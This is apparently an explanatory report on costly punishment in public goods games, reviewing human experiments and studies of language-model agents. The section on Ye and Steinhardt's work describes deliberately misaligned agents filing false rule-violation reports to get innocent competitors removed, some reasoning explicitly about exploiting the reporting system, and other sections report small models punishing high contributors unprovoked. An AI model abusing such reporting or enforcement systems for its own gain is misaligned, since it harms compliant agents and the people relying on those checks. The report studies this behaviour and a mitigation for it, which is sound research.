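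A direct test would put an agent in a public goods game with a scripted partner that deducts 0, 2 or 4 points from it, and then let the agent deduct points in return. The zero condition shows how much the agent deducts without provocation. If an agent deducts 1 point after losing none and 3 after losing 4, its retaliation rate is (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5, rather than 3/4 = 0.75, because it would have deducted one of those points anyway. The partner should sometimes punish the agent for free riding and sometimes for contributing, because an agent that retaliates only against antisocial punishment may help a group, as the players at Brown did. Two copies of the agent should then play each other for long enough to show whether an exchange of deductions dies out.

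## When does punishment leave a group better off?

Even if nobody retaliates, each deduction point makes the group poorer, so punishment can raise contributions and still leave players with less money. Most of the experiments described so far focused on contributions. Net efficiency measures whether punishment left the group better off. It is the group's earnings with punishment available, after all costs and losses, minus its earnings without punishment.

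### What a deduction point has to achieve

In the standard game, each contributed token adds 0.6 tokens to the group's earnings, and each deduction point destroys 4. To pay for itself, a point has to raise later contributions by 4/0.6, or about 6.7 tokens. More generally, if each token in the pot pays m to each of n players, and each token spent on punishment removes k from the target, the required increase per point is:

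(1 + k)/(n × m − 1)

In the first example in this report, three contributors assigned six points to a lone free rider, which destroyed 24 tokens. If he gives all 20 tokens in each round from then on, the group earns 12 more per round and recovers its loss in two rounds. If he gives only 2 tokens more than before, recovery takes 20 rounds. The group can't recover the loss from points assigned in the last round, because there are no later rounds in which he could give more.

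Real players often raise their contributions only slightly after being punished. If the increases that Fu and Putterman estimated for the 16 student pools lasted, a group would recover the cost of a punishment point after about seven rounds in the less antisocial half of the pools. In the other half, this would take about 20 rounds, twice as long as the game. These figures may underestimate the benefit of punishment, because some people contribute out of fear of it and never receive any points.

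*Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation* (Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange, 2011), the largest summary of the evidence up to then, combined 187 results on rewards and punishments. On average, punishment raised cooperation by 0.70 standard deviations. In games like Fehr and Gächter's, the effect was much larger in fixed groups (1.02) than in groups that changed every round (0.37). The summary covers only cooperation, so it doesn't settle whether punishment leaves a group better off. Balliet and colleagues note that incentives can increase cooperation and still be a very inefficient solution.

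The meta-analysis also found that punishment raised cooperation about as much when spending one unit of money removed one unit from the target (0.87) as when it removed three (0.84). If players assigned the same number of points in both cases, one-to-one punishment would destroy half as much money in total, counting what the punisher spends. But the meta-analysis doesn't report how many points players assigned, and only five studies used the one-to-one ratio.

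### Ten rounds or fifty

Many early experiments lasted ten rounds or fewer, which gave groups little time to recover the cost of punishment. According to *The benefits of punishment* (2008), a news report, economists at Nottingham suspected that this was why punishment had seemed to cost more than it gained. In *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment*, Gächter, Renner and Sefton (2008) compared games of 10 and 50 rounds. Players stayed in groups of three, and each token in the pot paid every member 0.5 tokens. As is usual, each punishment point cost the punisher one token and the target three, so it had to raise contributions by 8 tokens for the group to break even.

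Balliet and colleagues calculated that punishment raised contributions by 0.71 standard deviations in the short game and 1.95 in the long one. In roughly the first ten rounds of the long game, punishment reduced earnings by more than the extra cooperation raised them. After that, cooperation stayed high and players rarely punished. Over all 50 rounds, players who could punish earned considerably more than those who couldn't. In Jeanna Bryner's *Threat of Punishment Works, Study Suggests*, Gächter says that punishment works as a threat because free riders know there are punishers around. National Geographic's *Why punishment is worth it in the end* adds that earnings fell in the 50th round, when some players punished with impunity.

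The result is limited because, as Engelmann and Nikiforakis point out, the experiment restricted the punishment strategies players could use. For example, the screen listed the other players anonymously and in random order, so a player who wanted revenge couldn't track one person from round to round.

The long-run gain was also small in a close replication. Ambrus and Greiner (2011), in *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, used the same group size, returns and number of rounds with students in Sydney, but players had to contribute all 20 tokens or none. Punishment more than doubled contributions but raised earnings by only 0.9 tokens per player per round, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.74). A long game gives the benefits of punishment time to exceed its costs, but doesn't guarantee a net gain.

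How a group starts may matter as much as how long it plays. In an experiment by Rockenbach and Wolff (2017), players carried their earnings over into the next round. Groups that achieved lasting cooperation punished cautiously, and the punished players didn't retaliate. Where players punished low contributors heavily in the first round, the targets often retaliated immediately and the group did badly. Groups that never punished non-cooperation also did badly, because free riding spread. It's hard to know how much of this is causal, since patient people may both punish gently and cooperate well.

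### The top earners who didn't punish

In *Winners don't punish* (2008), Dreber, Rand and colleagues had 104 people in Boston play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs. Each pairing had a 75 percent chance of continuing after every round. Cooperating cost a player 1 unit and gave the partner 2 or 3 units, depending on the version. Defecting took 1 unit from the partner. In half of the sessions, players could also punish instead of cooperating or defecting in a round, paying 1 unit to remove 4 from the partner.

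A cooperative choice therefore adds 1 or 2 units to the pair's total, a defection adds nothing, and a punishment subtracts 5. The average earnings in the table follow from how often players made each choice.

| | Partner receives 2 | Partner receives 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation without punishment | 21.2% of choices | 43.0% |
| Cooperation with punishment | 52.4% | 59.7% |
| Choices to punish | 7.6% | 5.8% |
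| Average earnings per round without punishment | 0.21 units | 0.86 units |
| Average earnings per round with punishment | 0.14 units | 0.90 units |

In the first version, cooperation more than doubled, but the losses from punishment cancelled the gain. Dreber and colleagues found no significant difference in average earnings in either version. When cooperating gave the partner 2 units, each punishment would have had to turn five defections into cooperation to make up for its losses, but pairings lasted only a little over three rounds on average.

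The title refers to how individual players fared. Those who punished more earned less, and in the first version the five top earners never punished. Dreber and colleagues considered whether these winners had been lucky to meet cooperative partners. They found that winners tended to respond to defection by defecting, while low earners tended to respond by punishing. They conclude that punishment is maladaptive in games of cooperation and may have evolved for other purposes, such as dominance.

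But punishment that is bad for the punisher isn't necessarily bad for the group. Players changed partners often, so someone who learned to cooperate after being punished may have benefited a later partner. People who never punished may also have earned more because their partners feared punishment. In a pair, defecting in response to a defector hurts only that person, but in a larger group it also hurts cooperators.

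### When contributors look like free riders

In all these experiments, players knew exactly what the others had done. In the other half of Ambrus and Greiner's experiment, the record was sometimes wrong. Each contribution had a 10 percent chance of appearing on the others' screens as "no contribution". Free riders never appeared as contributors, and all players knew these rules.

Under standard punishment, each token spent removed 3 tokens from the target, who couldn't lose more than they had earned that round. Under strong punishment, each token spent removed 6, with no such limit. The table shows averages per player and round for all 339 students.

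| | Contribution, out of 20 | Points assigned | Net earnings | Net efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate record, no punishment | 5.6 | – | 22.8 | – |
| Accurate record, standard punishment | 12.4 | 0.64 | 23.7 | +0.9 |
| Accurate record, strong punishment | 17.6 | 0.48 | 25.5 | +2.7 |
| Faulty record, no punishment | 4.0 | – | 22.0 | – |
| Faulty record, standard punishment | 9.6 | 1.45 | 19.1 | −2.9 |
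| Faulty record, strong punishment | 16.0 | 0.65 | 23.5 | +1.5 |

With a faulty record, standard punishment still more than doubled contributions, but players assigned over twice as many punishment points as with an accurate one. They kept punishing throughout the game, and earnings levelled off in the second half, so more rounds would probably not have helped. Contributors who were punished were less likely to contribute in the next round. Punishing actual free riders changed their behaviour less than it did with an accurate record, perhaps because some reasoned that they could lose tokens even if they contributed.

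The more players contribute, the larger the share of apparent free riders who are innocent. If 80 percent of players contribute, as in the groups with strong punishment, about 29 percent of apparent free riders are innocent. At 95 percent, about two-thirds would be. If everyone contributed, at least one of the three players would still look like a free rider in 27 percent of rounds, and any punishment for it would be a mistake.

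Ambrus and Greiner write that standard punishment significantly lowered earnings when the record was faulty, but their direct comparison with groups that couldn't punish isn't significant (p = 0.32). Errors did make groups with standard punishment poorer than similar groups with an accurate record (p = 0.02). It's therefore safer to say that errors removed any benefit of standard punishment than that they turned it into a loss.

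Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni (2010) used shorter games and varied how accurately players could observe each other. According to Ambrus and Greiner, Grechenig et al. also found that punishment can make groups worse off when players can't observe each other reliably.

### Three hundred and sixty versions of the game

The number of rounds, the strength of punishment and the accuracy of the record all seem to matter, but different teams varied them in different experiments. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) varied 14 features at once in an online experiment with 7,100 participants. The features included group size (2 to 20), the number of rounds (1 to 30), and whether players could chat, reward each other or see each other's earnings. They tested 360 conditions, in pairs that were identical except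 that players could punish in only one of the two.

Different games offer different possible gains, so the researchers put earnings on a common scale:

normalised efficiency = (group earnings − earnings if nobody contributes)/(earnings if everyone contributes everything − earnings if nobody contributes)

In the standard game, a group that earns 80 tokens scores 0 and a group that earns 128 scores 1. A group of three contributors and one free rider earns 116 tokens, a score of 0.75. Six deduction points reduce its total to 92 tokens and its score to 0.25.

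The experiment had two waves. The first covered 320 conditions, mostly with one group each, and the second covered 40 new ones with 8 to 12 groups each.

| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions, first wave | 73% | 80% |
| Contributions, second wave | 74% | 82% |
| Normalised efficiency, first wave | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Normalised efficiency, second wave | 0.72 | 0.68 |
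| Least favourable setting, second wave | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| Most favourable setting, second wave | 0.63 | 0.81 |

On average, punishment raised contributions and lowered efficiency, although the second wave's drop in efficiency was only borderline significant (p = 0.056). Alsobay and colleagues emphasise the range of effects, from a 44 percent reduction in efficiency to a 43 percent improvement. The 43 percent comes from the first wave, where they had to pool similar conditions to get an estimate. The largest improvement in the second wave was 29 percent.

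Earnings also change less than these percentages suggest. In the standard game, a fall from 0.72 to 0.40 would reduce the group's earnings from about 115 tokens to 99, or by 13 percent. The most extreme of 20 estimates will also usually be partly due to chance. By the researchers' measure, only about a third of the variation between estimates reflected real differences between settings. The range is good evidence that punishment helps some groups and harms others, but the true extremes are probably closer together.

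The researchers then trained a statistical model on the first wave to predict how efficient groups in the second wave would be with punishment. The model used the features of the game and the efficiency of similar groups without punishment, and it explained about half of the variation. The average forecasts of 53 academics and of 500 laypeople explained almost none, and no individual forecaster predicted better than the model.

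To see which features mattered, the researchers shuffled the values of one feature at a time and checked how much worse the predictions became:

- Communication mattered most. Shuffling it raised the prediction error by 60 percent, and the model predicted better results when players could chat.
- Framing came second, at 18 percent. In some games the tokens started in the pot and players could withdraw them. Punishment then worked better if players could withdraw any amount, but worse if they had to choose between all and nothing.
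- The number of rounds added 11.5 percent. Longer games made punishment more effective only if players could communicate.
- The chance to reward others added 4.6 percent, and consistently helped.
- The damage done per coin spent on punishment made almost no difference.

Some of the 60 percent found for communication may reflect the general benefit of talking. The model predicts how well groups do with punishment, and communication helps groups cooperate even without it. The model accounts for how groups did without punishment, but in the first wave that figure usually came from a single group, so it was noisy.

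The last result seems to conflict with Ambrus and Greiner's finding that stronger punishment raised both contributions and earnings. But their stronger punishment removed 6 tokens per token spent, while Alsobay and colleagues tested no ratio above 4. The finding about longer games is also hard to reconcile with Gächter, Renner and Sefton's result, since their game had no chat. Their fifty rounds fall outside the range that Alsobay and colleagues tested, so both results could be right.

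The study appeared in *Science* in April 2026. Abdullah Almaatouq, one of the researchers, warns in MIT Sloan's *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026) that these games differ greatly from real-world settings such as vaccination. He advises policymakers to run a similar experiment in their own setting.

### Judging a group and judging one agent

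Net efficiency is a sensible way to decide whether a group should have a punishment option, but the result depends on how many rounds we count. Suppose a group of four assigns 10 punishment points in each of the first three rounds, which destroys 120 tokens in total. From the fourth round on, its members together contribute 20 more tokens a round than they would have without punishment, which raises their combined earnings by 12 tokens a round. The group is 36 tokens behind after 10 rounds and 444 ahead after 50. A group that would cooperate fully without punishment can't gain from it over any number of rounds.

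It's harder to judge the enforcer by net efficiency. An agent may punish only free riders, and only moderately, but still lose the group money because its targets retaliate or ignore the punishment. Low contributors responded much less to punishment in some student pools than in others, but that doesn't mean the punishers in the less responsive pools were worse at choosing whom to punish.

When a threat of punishment succeeds, it is hard to tell who would carry it out. With an accurate record of contributions and strong punishment, Ambrus and Greiner's players almost stopped punishing after the first few rounds. From then on, a player who was ready to punish any free rider and one who would never punish anybody could both have assigned zero points. The group's earnings include the benefit of the threat but don't show who would have carried it out. An experimenter can find out by adding a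 scripted player who stops contributing and seeing who punishes it.

An experimenter could measure how one agent's punishment affects group earnings by running many groups of the same kind, half with the agent and half with a copy of it that can't assign points. The other players shouldn't know which version they have. The difference in earnings between the two sets of groups estimates the effect, including any deterrence from the threat that early punishment creates.

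Testing whether an agent's punishment helps its groups requires several kinds of partner, because a single average would mostly reflect which partners the agent happened to meet. For example, an agent might gain 60 tokens for groups in which free riders give in and lose 80 for groups in which they retaliate. It would look helpful if free riders gave in in four-fifths of its groups (+32 on average) and harmful if they did so in only half (−10).

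Even if an agent's punishment reliably left its group better off, that wouldn't show why the agent punishes. A spiteful agent could also help the group if most of its partners were free riders, because its deductions would mostly hit players who could still contribute more.

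## How do language-model agents punish in public goods games?

In the experiments described so far, language models could pay to punish someone as victims or bystanders, in separate decisions with new players each time. Several researchers have also let groups of models play a public goods game over many rounds and deduct points from one another. The models they tested range from ones small enough to run on a laptop to OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini. None is a frontier model released in 2026, so the results may not hold for the strongest current systems.

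### Contributions with and without punishment

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) used Herrmann and colleagues' game to test open-weight Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. Four copies of the same model played ten rounds together and could punish each other anonymously at the usual price.

| Parameters | Final contribution without punishment | Final contribution with punishment | Change |
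|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 |
| 1.5 billion | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 |
| 3 billion | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 |
| 7 billion | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 |
| 14 billion | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 |
| 32 billion | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 |

Contributions were slightly lower with the punishment option at every size. Teo gives no margins of error for these averages, so the smallest differences could be due to chance, though it would be odd for all six to fall in the same direction by chance.

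Teo contrasts these falls with a rise of about 12 tokens among people, from 3.0 to 15.2. None of the Qwen models could have matched that rise, because they all gave more than 8 tokens in the last round without punishment and the maximum was 20. People's contributions usually decline when they can't punish, but the models' contributions stayed flat or rose, so punishment had no decline to prevent.

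The 12-token benchmark also doesn't represent all 16 student pools that Herrmann and colleagues studied. Punishment did not significantly raise contributions in five of them, so it is not unusual for a group to gain nothing from punishment.

The label on the deductions mattered about as much as whether the models could make them. Teo ran four versions of the prompt, calling them deductions, fees, points or punishment, with the same price and damage. The 14-billion model contributed 10.7 tokens in the last round when the prompt said "punishment" and 5.9 when it said "points". This 4.8-token gap is more than twice the fall in the table, which comes from the "deduction" version. With "fees", the 7-billion model contributed 16.0 tokens, slightly more than without any punishment. Teo correctly concludes that harsher words did not consistently lower contributions, but such large and irregular differences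 make it hard to trust a fall of 2 tokens.

The result looks more solid because Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, found something similar in a wider range of models. The study's benchmark, SILICA, compares groups of AI agents with published results from human experiments. It covers twelve open-weight models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Phi and DeepSeek-R1 families, all of which run on a single consumer graphics card. The public goods game had the same group size, endowment, return and price of punishment as Teo's.

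The option to punish significantly lowered final contributions in four of the nine models that Bin Tareaf could compare. The largest fall was 53 percent of the endowment, or more than 10 of the 20 tokens. In the median model, each agent spent 2.5 tokens per round on punishment, while the students in Rennes assigned 1.5 points each when they had one chance to punish per round. Punishment at 2.5 tokens destroys 10 tokens per agent per round, nearly as much as the 12 that full cooperation would add.

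### Whom did the models punish?

Teo also measured the targeting slope, the change in punishment received for each extra token the target contributed. A positive slope means that higher contributors receive more punishment. The retaliation correlation in the table shows whether agents that received more punishment in one round punished more in the next.

| Parameters | Targeting slope, all rounds | Targeting slope, round 1 | Retaliation correlation |
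|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.62 | 1.41 | 0.02 |
| 3 billion | −0.01 | 0.01 | −0.03 |
| 7 billion | 0.54 | −0.54 | −0.13 |
| 14 billion | 0.41 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| 32 billion | −0.25 | −0.30 | 0.04 |

A slope of 0.62 means that a player who gives 20 tokens can expect about six more punishment points than one who gives 10. Only the 32-billion-parameter model clearly punished low contributors more than high contributors.

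The 1.5- and 14-billion-parameter models punished high contributors more in round 1, before there were any deductions to avenge, so revenge can't explain why they started. Teo describes this as a reflex against the most conspicuous contributor. The 7-billion-parameter model doesn't fit that description, because it punished low contributors more at first and high contributors more only in later rounds.

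The near-zero retaliation correlations are weaker evidence against revenge in later rounds than they seem. The punishment prompt that Teo prints lists only what each member contributed in the current round. It doesn't mention earlier deductions, so agents couldn't retaliate for tokens they didn't know they had lost. Even a very vengeful model would probably have had a correlation near zero in this experiment. The same prompt makes the 7-billion-parameter model's reversal harder to explain. Only the contributions changed from round to round, so the reversal must come from them or from chance.

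The small models may also have misunderstood the task. The prompt lists what each member gave, and the model has to assign each of them a number. A model that mistakes the points for a reward, or just writes larger numbers next to larger contributions, will produce a positive slope without hostility to contributors. Some models evidently had trouble answering, because Teo's software couldn't read some of the replies. It counted these as zero points, so the true amount of punishment may be higher than reported. Asking each model who would end up with fewer tokens would show whether it had understood.

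The study is a working draft about a single family of models, and the slopes changed substantially with the wording of the prompt. Teo calls the targeting results a secondary observation that needs replication. The results show that some small models can punish contributors without provocation, but they don't support a trend with model size, since the slope rises, falls and rises again before turning negative.

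### Did punishment cause the falls?

In Bin Tareaf's data, contributions fell more in models that spent more on punishment, with a rank correlation of −0.84 across 11 models. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B never punished, and their contributions didn't change. Bin Tareaf concludes that the agents respond to punishment in the opposite way from people.

The two models whose agents didn't punish are weak support for this. Even without a punishment option, Qwen3-8B agents gave all 20 tokens in the first and last rounds of every run, and Qwen3-14B agents gave exactly 10. When every member gives the same amount, there is no free rider to punish, so the steady contributions may have caused the lack of punishment rather than resulted from it.

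Qwen3-4B also contributed everything in the version without punishment, but it paid for some punishment when that was an option. Unless it contributed less in those runs, it was punishing full contributors.

For the other models, too, the correlation could mean that punishment lowers contributions or that falling contributions lead to punishment. If contributions fall for some other reason and agents punish low contributors, the models with the largest falls will also spend the most on punishment. Comparing groups with and without the punishment option shows that adding it lowered contributions in four models, but not how. Agents may have given less after losing tokens, or they may have read about punishment in the rules and treated the game as hostile from the start.

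The timing of the fall would help separate these explanations, since a fall in round 1 can't be a response to deductions. In later rounds, researchers could compare agents that gave the same amount but lost different numbers of tokens. Bin Tareaf has published the complete record of the runs, so others could make both checks without new experiments. Deducting tokens from randomly chosen agents would be a stronger test, since the deductions wouldn't depend on what each agent had contributed.

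Bin Tareaf's punishment results don't show whom the agents punished, which also matters. Lower contributions would be an understandable response if the heaviest spenders on punishment targeted contributors. But if they punished free riders and contributions still fell, the agents would be less like people in most of Herrmann and colleagues' student pools. The finding has the lowest grade in the benchmark's own grading system, "exploratory".

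### Higher contributions, lower earnings

In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) put four different models in each group: Mixtral 8x22B, Qwen 2.5 72B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3. The groups played ten rounds with the usual return from the pot and the usual price of punishment. In some groups, each agent could send one word to the others before contributing.

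| | Share of tokens contributed | Average earnings | Estimated earnings before punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 48% | 184.4 | 258 |
| One-word messages | 71% | 127.5 | 285 |

If these contribution rates are averages over ten rounds, as the estimates in the last column assume, punishment reduced each agent's earnings by about 73 tokens without messages and 158 with them. In both cases, agents earned less than the 200 tokens each would have kept if nobody had contributed or punished.

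Madmoun and Lahlou write that agents that signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. They don't count who punished whom, so this is only one possible explanation. Another is that messages may have raised expectations, and agents punished others for breaking what looked like a promise.

In another version, the experimenters multiplied the pot by 4 instead of 1.6. Messages then raised contributions from 55 to 100 percent and earnings from 457.9 to 480 tokens. But with four players, a multiplier of 4 returns every contributed token in full to the contributor, so a player gains nothing by keeping tokens and there is no social dilemma. The earnings are also lower than expected, since ten rounds of full contributions should have earned each agent 800 tokens. Either these games were shorter or the agents went on punishing one another while everyone cooperated, and the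 paper doesn't explain which. This discrepancy also makes the estimates in the table less certain.

The study's main purpose was to test whether agents could learn from simpler games. Some groups first played prisoner's dilemmas and a public goods game without punishment. After each game, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a short lesson, which the experimenters added to the agents' later prompts. In the final game, these agents earned 153.6 tokens, compared with 211.7 for agents without training. When generic advice replaced the lessons, agents earned 251.1, so the lessons seem to have caused the lower earnings. One lesson described defecting from the first round as the dominant strategy.

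A group that contributes nothing still earns 200 tokens per agent, so low contributions alone can't explain earnings of 153.6. Punishment must have lowered earnings by at least 46 tokens per agent. This is worrying for anyone who gives agents written summaries of past conflicts, though the experiment doesn't show whether the lessons made agents punish more or only contribute less.

The agents' explanations describe both careful and careless punishment. A DeepSeek-V3 agent punished the lowest contributor, who had given 10 tokens when the others had given 12 to 15. A Mixtral agent chose not to punish because it might start a cycle of retaliation. In the last round of another game, a Qwen agent contributed nothing and wrote that others had punished it heavily even though it had given about the average. Such a reaction could explain the falls Bin Tareaf found, but the agent also noted that no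 future rounds remained, and that alone would have been enough reason to keep its tokens.

The prompts probably encouraged punishment. They told agents to maximise their own score and asked them to decide whether punishment was worthwhile "to enforce cooperation", so an agent that punished may have been following that suggestion.

### When models can also reward

Teo's and Bin Tareaf's agents could deduct tokens or do nothing. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also let agents reward each other and choose their group. In each of 15 rounds, seven copies of a model each joined one of two groups and then decided how much to contribute to that group's pot. In one group, members could pay 1 token to take 3 from another member or to give another member 1. The other group had no punishments or rewards. Agents paid for punishments and rewards from a separate allowance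 of 20 tokens and kept whatever they didn't spend.

The experiment is based on a 2006 study of people by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach. The table shows how often each model chose the group with punishments and rewards, how many punishment tokens it assigned for every reward token, and how much it contributed.

| | Chose punishments and rewards | Punishments per reward | Contribution, out of 20 |
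|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92.9% (by the end) | 1.66 | 18.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 0.06 | 18.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.5% | 0.05 | 14.3 |
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 0.00 | 13.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.9% | 0.50 | 14.9 |
| o1-mini | 28.0% | 0.60 | 5.4 |
| o1-preview | 47.6% | 0.08 | 9.2 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 42.9% | 0.22 | 9.3 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 100% | 0.71 | 11.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 70.5% | 0.88 | 12.6 |

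People punished more than they rewarded, while every model did the opposite. Rewarding leaves the group with more tokens, because a reward only moves a token from one member to another, while a punishment destroys four. The results also suggest that a game where deductions are the only option can make models look more punitive than they would if they could also reward. But the ratio of punishments to rewards doesn't show how much a model punished in total, or whom. A model that assigns one punishment and two rewards has the same ratio as one that assigns 50 punishments and 100 rewards.

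Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues emphasise that the reasoning models cooperated less. o1-mini gave 5 tokens or fewer in 69 percent of its decisions. Every reasoning model contributed less on average than every ordinary model, though the figures for o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort come from a single run each.

Llama, the most cooperative model, didn't seem to need the threat of punishment. When the researchers reduced the damage from punishment from 3 tokens to 1, or raised the price of punishing from 1 token to 3, Llama still gave between 18 and 19 tokens on average. These were single runs too, but they suggest that Llama chose the group with punishments and rewards for some reason other than effective deterrence.

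GPT-4o classified the written reasons that agents gave for their decisions. Among the four ordinary models, about 31 percent of the reasons for punishing or rewarding mentioned avoiding retaliation. The experimenters reshuffled the agents' numbers every round, so a particular punisher was hard to track down. The models may have been cautious out of habit, or may not have accounted for how well the reshuffling protected them.

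### Reporting innocent rivals

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, studied a harsher form of punishment. Their agents competed to market products on social media, to give chatbot answers that users preferred, or to catch fish from a shared lake. Each setting had rules, and agents could report others for breaking them. In the basic version, a single report removed the reported agent from the game, so it earned nothing in later rounds.

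Half of the agents in each population were compliant and half were misaligned. Ye and Steinhardt made the misaligned agents by training Qwen3-Next-80B on bad advice and insecure code, neither of which involved reporting. They made the compliant agents by training copies of the same model on good advice and secure code. A report counted as false if another model, GPT-5-mini, had not found that the target broke a rule.

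The misaligned agents' reports were mostly accurate in the fishery, but a much larger share were false in the marketing and chatbot settings. In those two settings, the reports removed compliant agents almost as fast as misaligned ones. Some misaligned agents explicitly reasoned about using reports to eliminate competitors, which the compliant agents never did.

Ye and Steinhardt argue that this difference is strategic. Removing any competitor helps a marketing agent win votes, whether or not the competitor has broken a rule. In the fishery, agents have a particular reason to remove those who take too many fish. But fishery agents could also see exactly how much everyone had caught, while a misleading advertisement is harder to recognise. Better information could explain part of the difference between settings, but not why misaligned agents made more false reports than compliant ones in the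 same setting.

Other agents did not get the special training but were prompted to win at all costs. In the marketing and chatbot settings, they made only slightly more false reports than compliant agents, unless the prompt also hinted at abusing the reporting system. In the fishery, they made far more false reports than the specially trained agents.

These reports aren't evidence of spite, since a false report can increase the reporter's own earnings. They are closer to the profitable punishment by bystanders that destabilised cooperation among people. Some of the reports judged false may have been correct. When Ye and Steinhardt checked GPT-5-mini's judgments with a stronger model, GPT-5-mini had missed violations more often than it had wrongly flagged them.

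Ye and Steinhardt then made the system track the reliability of each agent's reports and penalise repeated false reports increasingly heavily. Their best version removed half as many compliant agents as the basic one while removing the same share of misaligned agents.

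## Can made-up points make punishment costly for a language model?

A student who spends 2 tokens to punish a free rider goes home with less money. A language model that spends 2 points usually gives up nothing it could have used, because the points are only a number in its prompt. A sceptic can therefore object that the model's choice doesn't show that it wanted the other player to lose points. The model may only be writing what a fair-minded character would do.

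Economists call punishment costly when a student gives up $2 that they would otherwise have kept, even though economists can't observe how the student feels about losing it. By the same standard, punishment is costly for a model if the model gives up something it would otherwise choose to have. This addresses the part of the objection about feelings, because the standard applies even if a model feels nothing when it loses points.

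### People playing for imaginary money

Amir, Rand and Gal (2012), in *Economic Games on the Internet*, recruited 756 people online for four games. Some could earn up to $1 from the game, while others played for points with no cash value. In the dictator game, people gave away 44 percent of their points, which cost them no money, but only 33 percent when the stakes were real.

Rejecting an offer in the ultimatum game is closer to punishment. Among people with a clear minimum, real money made no significant difference to the lowest offer they would accept. But without real money, more people answered inconsistently, accepting a low offer and rejecting a higher one. This raised the rejection rate for some offers, so some apparent punishment in a hypothetical game may be carelessness.

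Other results are mixed. Amir and colleagues cite one earlier study in which real money had no effect on rejections and another in which it reduced them. In *Hypothetical and Real Incentives in the Ultimatum Game*, Gillis and Hettler (2007) compared real and hypothetical money in the ultimatum game and a public goods game. They found no significant difference in the public goods game, but in the ultimatum game hypothetical money did not consistently produce the same results as real money.

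Imaginary sums can influence people. Novakova and Flegr (2013), in *How Much Is Our Fairness Worth?*, gave 524 biology students a questionnaire about games worth between about $1 and $10,000. The students' minimum acceptable offers varied with the amount, even though they were unlikely to receive $10,000. However, the students knew from experience what money can buy, while a language model has only been trained on text about it.

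People may also follow social norms more closely when their choices are hypothetical. *Paying £1(£5) or nothing in dictator games* (2026) reports an online dictator game with 1,195 participants, in which choices clustered more tightly around an equal split when the money was imaginary. Similarly, a model might punish an unfair player because punishing seems like the approved answer.

If points mean nothing to a model, it should be compared with people who can punish for free. *Strengths of social ties modulate brain computations for third-party punishment* reports a small experiment in which bystanders punished unfair dictators about a third more severely when punishing was free than when they had to pay. Comparing a model that loses nothing with people who lose money could therefore make the model look more punitive than it is.

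### When rejection pays 40 points

To test whether models respond to points, Bin Tareaf changed the ultimatum game, in which a responder accepts or rejects an offered share of 100 points. Responders normally get nothing if they reject an offer, but in the altered version they get 40 points. A responder who rejects an offer of 10 therefore gives up 10 points in the usual game but gains 30 in the altered one. A responder that maximizes only its own points should accept every offer in the usual game and reject any offer below 40 in the altered one.

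Each of the benchmark's twelve models responded 20 times to each of nine fixed offers between 10 and 50 points. In the table, a threshold is the highest offer that a model tended to reject.

| What happened when rejection paid 40 points | Models |
|---|---|
| Rejected offers up to 37 and accepted 40 or more | R1-Distill |
| Threshold rose | Qwen3-14B (25 to 33), Qwen2.5-7B (33 to 40) |
| Threshold fell | Qwen2.5-14B (33 to 10), Mistral 7B (50 to 45) |
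| Threshold appeared at 30 | Qwen3-32B |
| Threshold did not move | Three models |
| No threshold in the altered game | Qwen3-8B, Phi-3, Llama 3.1 8B |

R1-Distill, a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1, was the only one of the twelve trained to reason at length, and the only one whose threshold Bin Tareaf counts as correct. Qwen2.5-7B's threshold is arguably correct too, because both choices have the same payoff at an offer of exactly 40.

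Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions, so it took 10 points each time it could have had 40. Bin Tareaf writes that it took 10 points instead of 40 in all 540 games, but it can only have done so in the games with an offer of 10.

At the other extreme, Qwen1.5-7B and Gemma 2 rejected nearly every offer in the usual game, even an equal split, giving up as many as 50 points. Those losses are a sacrifice made to punish only if points affect the models' choices. If they don't, a model would reject the same offer whether it lost 50 points or gained 30 by doing so, and the 50 points don't measure how strongly it prefers to punish. Counting rejections alone would still lead researchers to classify both models as very punitive and to report the lost points as a sacrifice.

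Rejecting an offer of 10 in both versions isn't enough to show such indifference, because someone who hates unfair offers would do the same. Accepting 10 points instead of 40 looks like better evidence, but it could also be generosity. Suppose the proposer gets nothing after a rejection, as in the usual game, and the responder values each of the proposer's points at w of its own. It then accepts an offer of x points if:

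x + w × (100 − x) > 40

For an offer of 10, this is true if w is above one third. Qwen3-8B's choices therefore fit both a fairly generous responder and one that ignores points.

The same applies to Qwen3-32B. Bin Tareaf considers it the clearest case of a memorised human threshold, because people often reject offers below about a third. But a responder with a w of 0.125 would also reject 30 points and accept 33, since accepting is worth 38.75 to it in the first case and about 41.4 in the second. The same responder would accept every offer in the usual game, which may be why Qwen3-32B had no threshold there. These choices therefore don't rule out that other models had preferences about the proposer's points, although Bin Tareaf concludes that only one model showed anything like a preference over outcomes.

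A simpler test would let the model choose between 10 and 40 points when nobody else's score is affected. Keeling and colleagues included such a control in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024), and all nine models they tested chose the most points in 50 out of 50 runs. But the prompt set maximising points as the goal, so the result shows that the models could follow that instruction, not that they would pursue points without it.

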